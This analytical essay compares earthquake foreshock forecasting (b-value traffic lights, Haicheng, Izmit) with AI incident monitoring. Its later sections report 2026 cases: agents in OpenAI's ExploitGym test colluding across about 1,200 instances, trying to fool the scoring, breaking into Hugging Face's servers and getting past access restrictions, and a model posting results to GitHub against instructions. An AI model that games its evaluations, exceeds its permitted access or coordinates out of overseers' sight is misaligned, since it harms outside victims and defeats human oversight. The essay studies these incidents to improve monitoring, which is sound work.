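The standard ETAS model does not allow for such a sign, because it draws every magnitude from the same distribution. If the b-value really changes, the chance of a large earthquake changes even when the number of small ones stays the same. For a given number of earthquakes above magnitude 2.5, a fall in b from 1.0 to 0.9 makes a magnitude 6.5 about 2.5 times as likely (10^0.4), and a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 makes it about one-sixth as likely. The traffic light is therefore a direct challenge to claim (b).

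The idea came from two sequences in 2016. After the Amatrice earthquake in August, the b-value near the fault dropped, and in late October a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck Norcia, 20 kilometres away. At Kumamoto, the b-value was also low during the 28 hours between the magnitude 6.5 and 7.3 earthquakes. In both places, the b-value rose after the larger earthquake.

Gulia and Wiemer then applied the rule to 58 past sequences from California, Japan, Italy and Alaska, of which 29 had usable data. The rule gave 18 green lights, 8 yellow and 3 red. Larger earthquakes followed two of the red lights, at Amatrice and Kumamoto. The third red light, after the 1984 Morgan Hill earthquake in California, was a false alarm.

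Gulia and Wiemer report an accuracy of 95 percent, or 20 out of 21, excluding yellow lights. A rule that always gave green would have been right in 19 of the same 21 cases, or 90 percent, without detecting anything. The two correct red lights are more impressive than the accuracy figure, and Gulia and Wiemer calculate that the chance of doing so well by luck was below 1 percent. But those red lights were for Amatrice and Kumamoto, the two sequences that originally supported the idea, so they aren't an independent test of it.

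The sample may also include a miss. The method gave the 1992 Joshua Tree earthquake a green light, but the larger Landers earthquake followed 66 days later, about 30 kilometres away. Gulia and Wiemer count that green light as correct, although they count Amatrice as a success because Norcia followed it after 67 days at a similar distance. If Joshua Tree was a foreshock of Landers, the method recognised two of three foreshock sequences rather than two of two.

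The magnitude 7.3 earthquake off Sanriku on 9 March 2011 would also have triggered a red light, because the b-value fell from 0.62 to 0.44. Offshore earthquakes are hard to locate, so Gulia and Wiemer had to include earthquakes up to 12 kilometres from the fault. They left this case out of their score because they had changed the method.

### Missing earthquakes and small samples

The usual formula for the b-value is

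b = 1 / (ln(10) × (M̄ − M_c)),

where M_c is the magnitude above which the catalogue is complete and M̄ is the average magnitude of the earthquakes above it. If b is 1, the average is 0.434 units above M_c. If b is 0.9, it is 0.483 units above. An error of only 0.05 in the average magnitude is therefore enough to turn a yellow light red.

Such an error is easy to make just after a large earthquake, when the catalogue is missing many small ones. The average recorded magnitude is then too high and the b-value too low. Van der Elst (2021), in *B-positive*, points out that this bias is in the same direction as the proposed warning sign. Gulia and Wiemer leave out the start of each sequence to avoid it, but there is no fixed rule for how much to leave out. They removed three days at Amatrice but only one hour at Kumamoto, where the larger earthquake came after 28 hours.

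Chance is another source of error. The uncertainty in a b-value calculated from N earthquakes is roughly b/√N, which is 14 percent for 50 earthquakes, the method's minimum, and 5 percent for 400. With only 50, the light can easily change colour by chance. Larger samples give steadier estimates but take longer to collect, and *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) warns that they can average away brief changes.

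Van der Elst developed an estimate that avoids most of the bias. It uses only the positive differences in magnitude between successive earthquakes, where the later earthquake is larger. If the network could record the smaller earthquake, it will almost always have recorded the larger one. These differences follow the same exponential law as the magnitudes, so they give the same b-value.

With this method, the b-value still fell during several recent foreshock sequences and recovered afterwards, but by less than Gulia and Wiemer had reported. Van der Elst concludes that measurement bias can't explain the whole drop, but that the rest may be too small for a real-time alarm. The abstract of a conference talk on the same estimate, published by the Californian earthquake research centre SCEC (2022), is more positive and describes the earlier findings as mostly confirmed.

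### Ridgecrest and Puerto Rico

The Ridgecrest earthquakes of July 2019 are a better test of the traffic light because they happened after it was designed. Gulia, Wiemer and Vannucci (2020) reported a red light after the magnitude 6.4 earthquake and a green one after the 7.1, as the method requires. Dascher-Cousineau, Lay and Brodsky (2020), in *Two Foreshock Sequences Post Gulia and Wiemer (2019)*, also found red after the 6.4, but only yellow after the 7.1.

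| | Gulia, Wiemer and Vannucci | Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the background catalogue | 1981 | 2000 |
| Aftershocks used to choose the fault plane of the 6.4 | First 24 hours | First hour |
| Background b-value for the 7.1 | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Change in b after the 7.1 | +26% | −10% |
| Light after the 7.1 | Green | Yellow |

The two groups measured similar b-values for the aftershocks themselves. The colours differ mainly because the groups compared those values with different backgrounds.

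Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues then repeated the analysis 1,000 times, varying within limits they considered reasonable the choices the method leaves to the analyst. The lights were right for both the foreshocks and the aftershocks in only 7.4 percent of the runs. The result was neutral in 76.7 percent and wrong in the remaining 16 percent or so.

In *Comment on “Two Foreshock Sequences Post Gulia and Wiemer (2019)”*, Gulia and Wiemer (2021) objected that this test was unfair. They listed six departures from their method and calculated that one background b-value came from about 1 percent of the data they would have used. In *Reply to “Comment on ‘Two Foreshock Sequences Post Gulia and Wiemer (2019)’”*, Dascher-Cousineau, Lay and Brodsky (2021) replied that four of the six followed the published instructions.

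The choice of starting year shows why the two groups could not settle the matter. Gulia and Wiemer preferred 1981 because a longer catalogue gives a steadier b-value. Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues chose 2000 to avoid a cluster of earthquakes near Ridgecrest in 1995 and others that followed the 1992 Landers earthquake. Both choices fit the original paper's instructions to use several years of data and, where necessary, to avoid earlier sequences.

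The choice of fault plane was just as open. The magnitude 6.4 earthquake broke two faults at right angles, a case the original paper didn't cover. That paper said one to several hours of aftershocks are usually enough to identify the right plane. Gulia and Wiemer had used 24 hours in their own work but acknowledge that they had not said so.

The critics had also corrected twice for small earthquakes missing from the catalogue, which Gulia and Wiemer called an error. When Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues made the correction only once, the light after the magnitude 7.1 earthquake was red instead of yellow, wrongly indicating that a larger earthquake was coming.

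Gulia and Wiemer are right that a test should not alter the method, but the instructions don't yet define a single method if qualified seismologists can follow them and get different colours. Gulia and Wiemer compare the problem to cooking, where even a detailed recipe doesn't guarantee the same dish.

The Puerto Rico earthquakes of 2019 and 2020 are less informative. Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues got a red light after the largest, a magnitude 6.4 on 7 January 2020, but no larger one had followed by 19 December. Gulia and Wiemer got a green light with their original code, although they consider the magnitudes in the local catalogue too inconsistent for either result to count. Both groups agree that this was not a strict test.

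At Kumamoto, the colour of the light depended on the area analysed. *Changes in seismicity pattern due to the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake sequence* (2021) divided the region into parts and found that the northern part would have had a green light before the magnitude 7.3 earthquake. The paper suggests that slow slip on the neighbouring fault had relieved the stress there, and proposes that signs of such slip should trigger a red light. This may be correct, but a rise in b could then mean either safety or danger depending on the place, and analysts would need some other way to tell which beforehand.

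In *Improving the Foreshock Traffic Light Systems for Real-Time Discrimination* (2024), Gulia, Wiemer and colleagues addressed the problem of analysts' choices with a version that uses van der Elst's estimate and needs no expert judgement. It can give a colour one hour after an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more. They report that six additional sequences agree with the hypothesis. *The performance of the Foreshock Traffic Light System for the period 2016-2024*, by the same group, describes further tests, some of them in real time.

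Automation removes the most serious objection from Ridgecrest, because everyone who runs the program on the same catalogue should get the same colour. But six sequences is a small sample when only about one in twenty leads to a larger earthquake, so a rule that always gave green would also do well on most samples of that size. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics*, from September 2026, still cautions against treating changes in the b-value as direct evidence of a coming large earthquake.

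### Izmit, 1999

On 17 August 1999 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck near Izmit in Turkey and killed more than 17,000 people. Bouchon and colleagues (2011), in *Extended Nucleation of the 1999 Mw 7.6 Izmit Earthquake*, found a series of small foreshocks in the 44 minutes before the earthquake. They argued that slow slip at the base of the brittle crust had driven these foreshocks and then set off the mainshock.

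Bouchon and colleagues based their argument on the shapes of the seismic waves. Two earthquakes that break the same small patch of a fault produce nearly identical recordings at the same station, because the waves start in the same place and take the same path. According to Shwartz, the team had recordings of 18 foreshocks with similar waveforms, all from one station a few miles from the epicentre. If the same patch had broken repeatedly within an hour, something must have kept reloading it, and slow slip on the surrounding fault would do that. The team concluded that instruments near the fault might have detected the process and allowed a warning.

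*Nucleation of the 1999 Izmit earthquake by a triggered cascade of foreshocks* (Ellsworth and Bulut, 2018) added recordings from nine more stations. A single station can miss a small shift in position between foreshocks, especially if their waves arrive at nearly the same angle. Stations in other directions reveal the shift, because the waves reach some of them slightly earlier and others slightly later.

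Ellsworth and Bulut identified 26 foreshocks, and no two were identical. The largest progressed from west to east along the fault, each breaking a new section next to the previous one, as expected if each had triggered the next. Ellsworth and Bulut found no evidence of slow slip and nothing in the foreshocks to indicate that a large earthquake was coming.

The new locations remove the main reason for thinking that one patch broke repeatedly. They are weaker evidence against slow slip itself, because slow slip spreading along a fault could also produce foreshocks one after another in neighbouring places. In a 2021 paper on Izmit, Bouchon and colleagues still concluded that slow slip had started the earthquake.

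Even if Bouchon's group is right about the cause, the foreshocks at Izmit did not serve as a warning. The first analysis came 12 years after the earthquake and covered a single sequence. To use similar waveforms as an alarm, seismologists would also need to know how often such waveforms occur without a large earthquake following. Ellsworth and Bulut don't know why this chain of small earthquakes led to a magnitude 7.6 when so many others die out. Ellsworth thinks finding out will require instruments deep underground, close to where earthquakes begin.

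### Haicheng, 1975, and Tangshan, 1976

People acted on a foreshock sequence in time at Haicheng, in China's Liaoning province. Many residents had already left their homes when a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck at 7:36 p.m. on 4 February 1975. *Predicting the 1975 Haicheng Earthquake* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) reconstructs how this happened from declassified documents and interviews with witnesses.

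Chinese scientists had issued two official medium-term predictions for the region, but no official short-term one. On 1 February, small earthquakes began in an area that normally had few. Instruments recorded several hundred over the next four days, and the largest, of about magnitude 5, struck on the morning of the 4th. Early that day the provincial earthquake office reported that a larger earthquake was likely to follow. Wang and colleagues regard the actions of provincial scientists and officials that day as in effect a prediction, although nobody stated a time window for the whole region.

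The evacuation was very uneven. In Yingkou County, Cao Xianqing, the head of the county earthquake office, pressed for action, and the county government ordered people out of their homes. Elsewhere, local officials often made the decision themselves, and some residents left because the shaking had frightened them. Wang and colleagues consider the foreshocks the most important sign, but reports of changes in well water, ground movement and strange animal behaviour also influenced people. Cao relied partly on a book which claimed that a winter earthquake would follow heavy autumn rain.

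About 2,000 people died, including some who died later from cold or fires in temporary shelters. Wang and colleagues estimate that the evacuation saved thousands of lives. The local style of building and the early evening hour also kept deaths down.

At Haicheng, officials inferred from a growing cluster in a quiet area that a larger earthquake was more likely. The inference was sound but relied on ordinary clustering, not on any feature specific to foreshocks. Agnew and Jones's formula likewise gives more weight to a small earthquake on a quiet fault. The formula for average Californian sequences gives about a 0.2 percent chance of a magnitude 7 or more in the month after a magnitude 5. Even if the chance at Haicheng was ten times higher, an evacuation on the same evidence would usually be a false alarm.

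A few weeks earlier, in December 1974, a cluster of small earthquakes near Liaoyang, also in Liaoning, had caused a false alarm. People in some places left their homes, but no large earthquake came. On the afternoon of 4 February, the foreshocks near Haicheng became less frequent, as earthquakes do at the end of a swarm.

On 28 July 1976, less than 18 months after Haicheng, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Tangshan at 3:42 a.m. The official death toll was about 242,000. Tangshan had no foreshock sequence like Haicheng's. Scientists had noticed other supposed signs in the region, but these did not lead to an official warning.

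The approach used at Haicheng could not have worked at Tangshan, because there were no foreshocks. Even a perfect method for recognising foreshocks would fail for about half of large earthquakes, because they don't have any.

### How far the evidence supports claim (b)

No one has found a sign that reliably identifies foreshocks before the mainshock. At Haicheng, officials relied mainly on ordinary earthquake clustering. Such clustering may also explain the differences between swarms and foreshocks in Southern California. At Izmit, closer analysis removed the main evidence for a special process. These results support claim (b), but they come from a limited set of measurements, mostly made at the surface.

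Of these attempts, the drop in the b-value is the best evidence against claim (b), because part of the drop remained after van der Elst corrected for missing earthquakes. If the drop also appears in new sequences and isn't just a result of selecting sequences that included a larger earthquake, claim (b) is false, even if the drop is too small to justify an evacuation.

Testing this will take a long time. If one sequence in twenty leads to a larger earthquake, seismologists need about 400 sequences to observe 20 that do. Gulia and Wiemer found 29 usable sequences over 33 years in four well-monitored regions, and at that rate collecting 400 would take more than 450 years. Better networks in more countries would shorten the wait, and a very strong sign could be detected with fewer sequences. Gulia and Wiemer call for tests on future earthquakes, with rules agreed in advance and evaluators who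 did not build the model.

Zhuang and Sornette distinguish how predictable earthquakes are in principle from how well present models forecast them. Decades of failed warning signs show that present methods are poor at recognising foreshocks, but the faults may still contain further information, because seismologists have measured only a small part of what happens in the rock before an earthquake.

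## What it would take to call an AI incident a foreshock

To call an AI incident a foreshock in the seismological sense, people would need a list of incidents whose gaps are known, a common scale of size, a rule for deciding which incidents are related, and a larger incident that came later. Seismologists have all of these for earthquakes, though they argue about the details. For AI, the lists are patchy and depend on press coverage, and nobody has agreed on a scale or a rule. Unlike seismologists, though, AI investigators can sometimes tell directly from logs whether one event caused another.

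### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2026) use essentially these definitions in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, but note that no consensus had emerged by July 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, instead calls an event an incident if it caused harm and a hazard if harm was only plausible, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

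On 16 October 2026, three US agencies added the term "control incident" in voluntary guidance. The agencies were NIST (the national standards institute), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, is on NIST's website. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

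The guidance covers agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the guidance's definitions. In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the means of human oversight. A control near-miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

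An agent can therefore cause a control incident without harming anyone, and the same event can have a different name under each definition:

| Event | Wei and Heim | OECD | US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks out of its test environment and does no damage | Near miss | Hazard | Control incident |
| An agent tries to break out, but the barrier holds | Near miss | Hazard | Control near-miss |
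| A chatbot gives a wrong answer and a user comes to harm | Harm event | Incident | Neither |

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, that is not a control incident. Investigators may not know at first whether an agent was following hidden instructions, so they may have to relabel the incident later, as seismologists do with foreshocks.

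The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. They ask these organisations to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to the government. A list of these reports would cover laboratory tests much better than everyday use.

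### What the databases record

The best-known public list is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project started in November 2020. The public submits reports of possible incidents, and editors filter them and group reports of the same incident. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counted more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, 279 of them added that year. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers cases from international news, and the OECD acknowledges that public reports capture only part of what happens.

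Both lists depend on journalists. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database contains too many incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate, and probably too few less spectacular ones. Some harms, such as students relying too much on AI, never appear because they do not happen as separate events.

Earthquake catalogues are complete above a known magnitude, but the AI incident databases have no known equivalent threshold. They may include a trivial but funny chatbot error and miss a serious failure inside a company.

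What counts as one incident is also not always clear. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, with 19 related actions. A database could record this as 1, 10 or 19 incidents. Hoffmann notes that some entries in the AI Incident Database cover a single event, while others combine several that a news article had presented as one story. Seismologists sort events into clusters as a separate step, which other researchers can repeat with different rules. With AI incidents, a journalist may have done part of the sorting before the events reached the database.

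An executive at the security company Mitiga says in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or tests between July and October 2026, but he counts over 80. The companies may have left incidents out, or he may have split their accounts into smaller events.

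Reports can also arrive months late. The same article gives delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months before a company detected, disclosed or confirmed an incident. If a small AI failure raised the chance of a larger one for only a week, as earthquakes mostly do, the public would often learn of the small failure after the added risk had passed.

Legal duties to report incidents would help close these gaps. Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted them specifically for general-purpose AI, and the European rules had not yet been implemented. They add that fear of fines can discourage companies from reporting voluntarily to a regulator.

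### Counts, use and reporting

A rising number of incidents doesn't necessarily mean that AI systems have become more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* separates the number of reported incidents into how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how likely people are to report it. Roughly,

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share reported.

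Suppose there are 100 reported incidents in 10 million uses one year and 240 in 30 million the next. The count more than doubles, but the rate falls by a fifth, from 10 to 8 per million uses. This assumes that people report the same share of incidents in both years. If the share changes, the true rate could have moved a long way in either direction:

| | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
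| Uses | 10 million | 30 million | +200% |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 240 | +140% |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| True rate, if the share reported falls from 50% to 25% | 20 | 32 | +60% |
| True rate, if the share reported rises from 25% to 50% | 40 | 16 | −60% |

Even if reporting is constant, the falling rate of reported incidents per use is not entirely reassuring, because the total is rising. If one reported incident in a thousand is serious in both years, the expected number of serious ones rises from 0.1 to 0.24. Similarly, the more small earthquakes there are in a swarm, the greater the expected number of large ones. The total is therefore a better guide than the rate per use to whether to expect a serious incident soon, although the rate is a better measure of whether the systems themselves are getting safer.

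The framework estimates the trends in harm and use separately, with a confidence that depends on the data. It then classifies each type of incident as escalating, mitigating, concentrating, receding or unclassifiable.

Few public counts of AI incidents include the number of uses. One AI company disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500, according to Lebanon24, a Lebanese news site. The UK institute's rate of 10 in 122 is about 1,900 times higher, but the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary user's agent exceeds its instructions.

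### A check against self-driving cars

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested how well the AI Incident Database can track a changing risk. They borrowed their approach from epidemic surveillance, where health agencies must judge the state of an outbreak from incomplete reports. They divided the development of a type of AI incident into six phases and tried to determine which phase it was in at a given time.

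This can be tested with self-driving cars because California requires companies to report incidents to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The April 2026 version of *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* treats these reports as a reliable measure of incidents per distance travelled. The researchers could therefore check the phases they inferred from the database alone against the phases in the DMV data.

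They measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.062. If both sources assigned all six phases equally often, they would match 17 percent of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.062 would mean they matched about 22 percent of the time.

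This is a poor result, because self-driving cars should be an easy case. They are one kind of system, their crashes are separate events, and the press follows them closely. The database is unlikely to do better for agents in private tests, where outsiders often hear only what the company chooses to disclose.

Experts who read the same data found boundaries between periods that the statistics had missed, so Abraham and colleagues see their framework as a way to organise expert judgement, not replace it. That seems right for describing the past, but experts looking back may already know what happened next. A better test for warnings would be to have experts name the current phase each month, before they see the next month's data.

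The researchers also studied deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. A statistical test found one lasting change, in March 2022. For the next 43 months the estimated risk stayed 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how much values normally vary) above its earlier level. If the data are monthly and the months are independent, a shift this small takes about 22 months to stand out clearly from chance, since (2/0.43)² is about 22. Analysts applying that standard would have recognised the change only around the beginning of 2024. They also had no independent measure to compare with, so they couldn't have been sure that harm had increased and not just press coverage.

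At a NIST workshop in May, Sean McGregor, who heads the organisation behind the database, called for nowcasting measures, which estimate the present state of AI incidents from incomplete reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

### Size and relatedness

A foreshock must be smaller than its mainshock, so the comparison also requires a scale of size. An earthquake's magnitude doesn't depend on the damage it does, but people usually judge AI incidents by their harm, which depends heavily on where the failure happens. The same mistake by the same agent may delete a practice file or a company's entire code. Different kinds of harm are also hard to compare. Wei and Heim's examples include a $25.6 million scam, explicit deepfakes and help planning an attack with explosives, and no common unit covers all three.

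A scale based on harm works especially badly for near misses, because they would all have size zero and any harmful incident that followed would count as larger. Some industries instead grade a near miss by the safeguards that remained. This grade is closer to a magnitude because it measures the failure itself rather than luck in the outcome.

The US guidance includes severity scoring, but nobody can combine the scores into one catalogue if each company devises its own. Participants in the May workshop asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

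Without a common scale of severity, nobody can measure an AI equivalent of the b-value. So nobody can calculate how many serious failures to expect for every thousand minor ones, or tell whether that ratio is stable.

A foreshock must also be related to its mainshock, which seismologists judge largely by distance. Physical distance means little for AI, because copies of one model can run on computers all over the world. Two AI incidents might instead count as close if they involve the same model, company, test set-up or kind of harm. These measures can disagree, as when agents built on different models by two companies fail in the same badly built test. The number of AI "foreshocks" would depend on which measure is used, just as the number of real foreshocks depends on the declustering rule.

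Finally, a larger incident must follow. A company can often prevent one by repairing its AI system after a small failure, whereas nobody can repair a geological fault after a small earthquake. If the repair works, the small failure never becomes a foreshock, even though it was a useful warning. A list of AI foreshocks compiled in hindsight would therefore leave out the warnings that people acted on successfully, and make small failures look less useful as warnings than they were.

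### How a small failure can be linked to a larger one

A small failure can help cause a larger one, much as one earthquake triggers another. In 2026 an agent published a malicious software package during a test, and a security company and 14 other systems installed it, according to TechRadar. The first failure is informative because it creates a new danger that people can look for. Withdrawing the package, or cancelling a password that an agent has stolen, reduces the danger even if nobody knows why the agent did it.

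Two failures can also share a cause without either causing the other, as in the preparatory hypothesis about foreshocks. Some of Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a partner, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Any test with this set-up could lead an agent to attack a real system, whether or not an earlier test had gone wrong. The shared cause can also lie in the model. OpenAI's researchers attributed an attack on the AI company Hugging Face to training that had rewarded such behaviour, according to Lebanon24's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. A tendency learned in training is in every copy of the model, so a minor failure in one copy is evidence about all the others.

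A small example shows how informative a shared cause can be. Suppose 10 percent of AI systems have a hidden flaw. With the flaw, a system has a 50 percent chance of a small failure in its first month and a 10 percent chance of a large one in its second. Without it, the chances are 5 percent and 0.1 percent. Before anything happens, the chance of a large failure is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 1.1 percent.

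After a small failure, the chance that the system has the flaw rises from 10 to 53 percent, because 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045) is 0.53. The chance of a large failure becomes

0.53 × 0.1 + 0.47 × 0.001 = 5.3 percent,

or about five times as high. The small failure did nothing to cause the large one, so repairing its damage would not reduce the 5.3 percent. Finding and removing the flaw would reduce it to 0.1 percent. If the small failure came from something else, such as a user's typing error, it would not raise the chance at all.

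One AI failure can come before another without being a warning of it. Hoffmann describes how users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with a voice generator in 2023. Wei and Heim mention a case, reported in 2025, in which a general-purpose AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The fake voices were no evidence that the deletion would follow, because they involved deliberate misuse of one product and the deletion was an accident with another.

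Small and serious AI failures can rise and fall together even if they are unrelated, because both become more common as people use AI more. Someone who compared yearly totals might find that years with many small incidents also had many serious ones, and wrongly conclude that the small incidents were warnings. Dividing each total by the amount of use that year would remove at least the part of the pattern caused by changes in use.

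### Fitting an ETAS model to AI incidents

ETAS belongs to a family called self-exciting models, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Nobody appears to have published one for AI incidents. It might look like this:

λ(t) = μE(t) + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ) h(dᵢ).

E(t) is the amount of AI use at time t, μ is the rate of independent incidents per unit of use, and dᵢ is the distance between an earlier incident and the systems in question. The other terms have the same roles as in the earthquake model.

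AI use grows quickly. If it triples in a year, a model with a constant background rate will misclassify many of the extra incidents as triggered by earlier ones.

The model would also need the dates when incidents happened, not when they were reported. Anthropic found three incidents by searching old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed one, according to Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents. Incidents that happened weeks apart can therefore become public on the same day. A model fitted to report dates would show strong clustering, but much of it would come from companies prompting one another to search their records.

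There may also be too few AI incidents. Helmstetter and Sornette's study of Southern California used more than 22,000 earthquakes, while the AI Incident Database had about 1,200 incidents by October 2025, ranging from deepfakes to car crashes. The 30 or so disclosed agent incidents would be far too few to estimate the seven triggering parameters in the ETAS model of Seif and colleagues. Companies also replace their AI models within months or a few years, which leaves little time to measure a stable incident rate for any one model.

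Seismologists can't directly observe which earthquake triggered which, so they have to estimate it statistically. People investigating AI incidents might be able to trace triggering from records, because a complete log could show that an agent used a password another agent had stolen the day before. The US agencies recommend tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which investigators can reconstruct what each agent did. If companies shared these logs, researchers could count how many later incidents each incident directly caused and use the counts to calculate a branching ratio. Shared causes are harder to see in logs, because two agents can fail for the same reason without interacting. The agencies therefore also recommend checking similar agents for the same failure after an incident.

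## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and what was known when

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents from several developers exceeded their instructions that year, and this appears to be the largest such incident on public record. OpenAI staff had noticed some smaller incidents beforehand. Companies discovered others only when they searched their records after the attack.

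The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

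Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days inside OpenAI examining the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

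Early coverage, such as Fortune (2026) on 29 July, described the agents as looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still described agents searching for solutions. Six weeks after the attack, the people who had studied it most closely did not fully agree on what the agents were trying to do.

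### Three dates for each incident

What people could have learned from an incident depends on when it happened, when the developer noticed it and when the public found out.

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations during Anthropic's tests | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI model posts its results on public GitHub against instructions | At least several weeks before 20 July | Soon afterwards | 20 July |
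| OpenAI agents pass messages and reach the internet during training | 12–26 May | About 26 May | 5 August |
| OpenAI agents take administrator control of an internal server | 26 June | 27 June in part, 5 July more fully | By 26 August |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI agents take over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | 19 July | 19 July | By 26 August |
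| Agents act without permission in the UK AI Security Institute's tests | Late July | By 5 August | 5 August |

The public usually learned of these incidents last, but the attack on Hugging Face was an exception. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, when its investigators asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details they had found and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Willison (2026) noted this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

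Anyone could read the GitHub posting from the start, but OpenAI did not explain until 20 July that the model had posted it against instructions. Until then, readers could see the posting without knowing it was an incident.

The table covers only a small part of what happened. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It had made only 27 of these incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state also alleges incidents involving Wikipedia's operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, and Australian government websites. No court has tested these claims.

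### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

OpenAI responded most thoroughly to the GitHub incident, which it describes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model was built to work alone for long periods. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI gave it the task from a public contest, training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's rules, under which results are posted on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up.

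OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something forbidden. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access several weeks before 20 July and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

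This was a sensible response to a small failure, but a much larger one still followed, most likely because the attack came from a setting that OpenAI had not fixed. The new monitor covered employees' use of the model, while the ExploitGym agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its products. OpenAI later tested its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on sessions from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. In preliminary experiments, the usual product instructions and tools also made agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. The fix may therefore have worked well where OpenAI applied it, and may even have prevented an incident there, though nobody can now confirm that.

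OpenAI describes both the GitHub model and the main model behind the attack as unusually persistent, but that does not establish that they were the same model.

The other early signs came from OpenAI's training and testing systems. On 8 May an agent in training received a task it could not complete, because the files it needed were online and it had no internet access. It tried to get access and failed. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note on a shared internal server asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around then, an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden access.

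On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving through the network from there. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this decision and the May sightings among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

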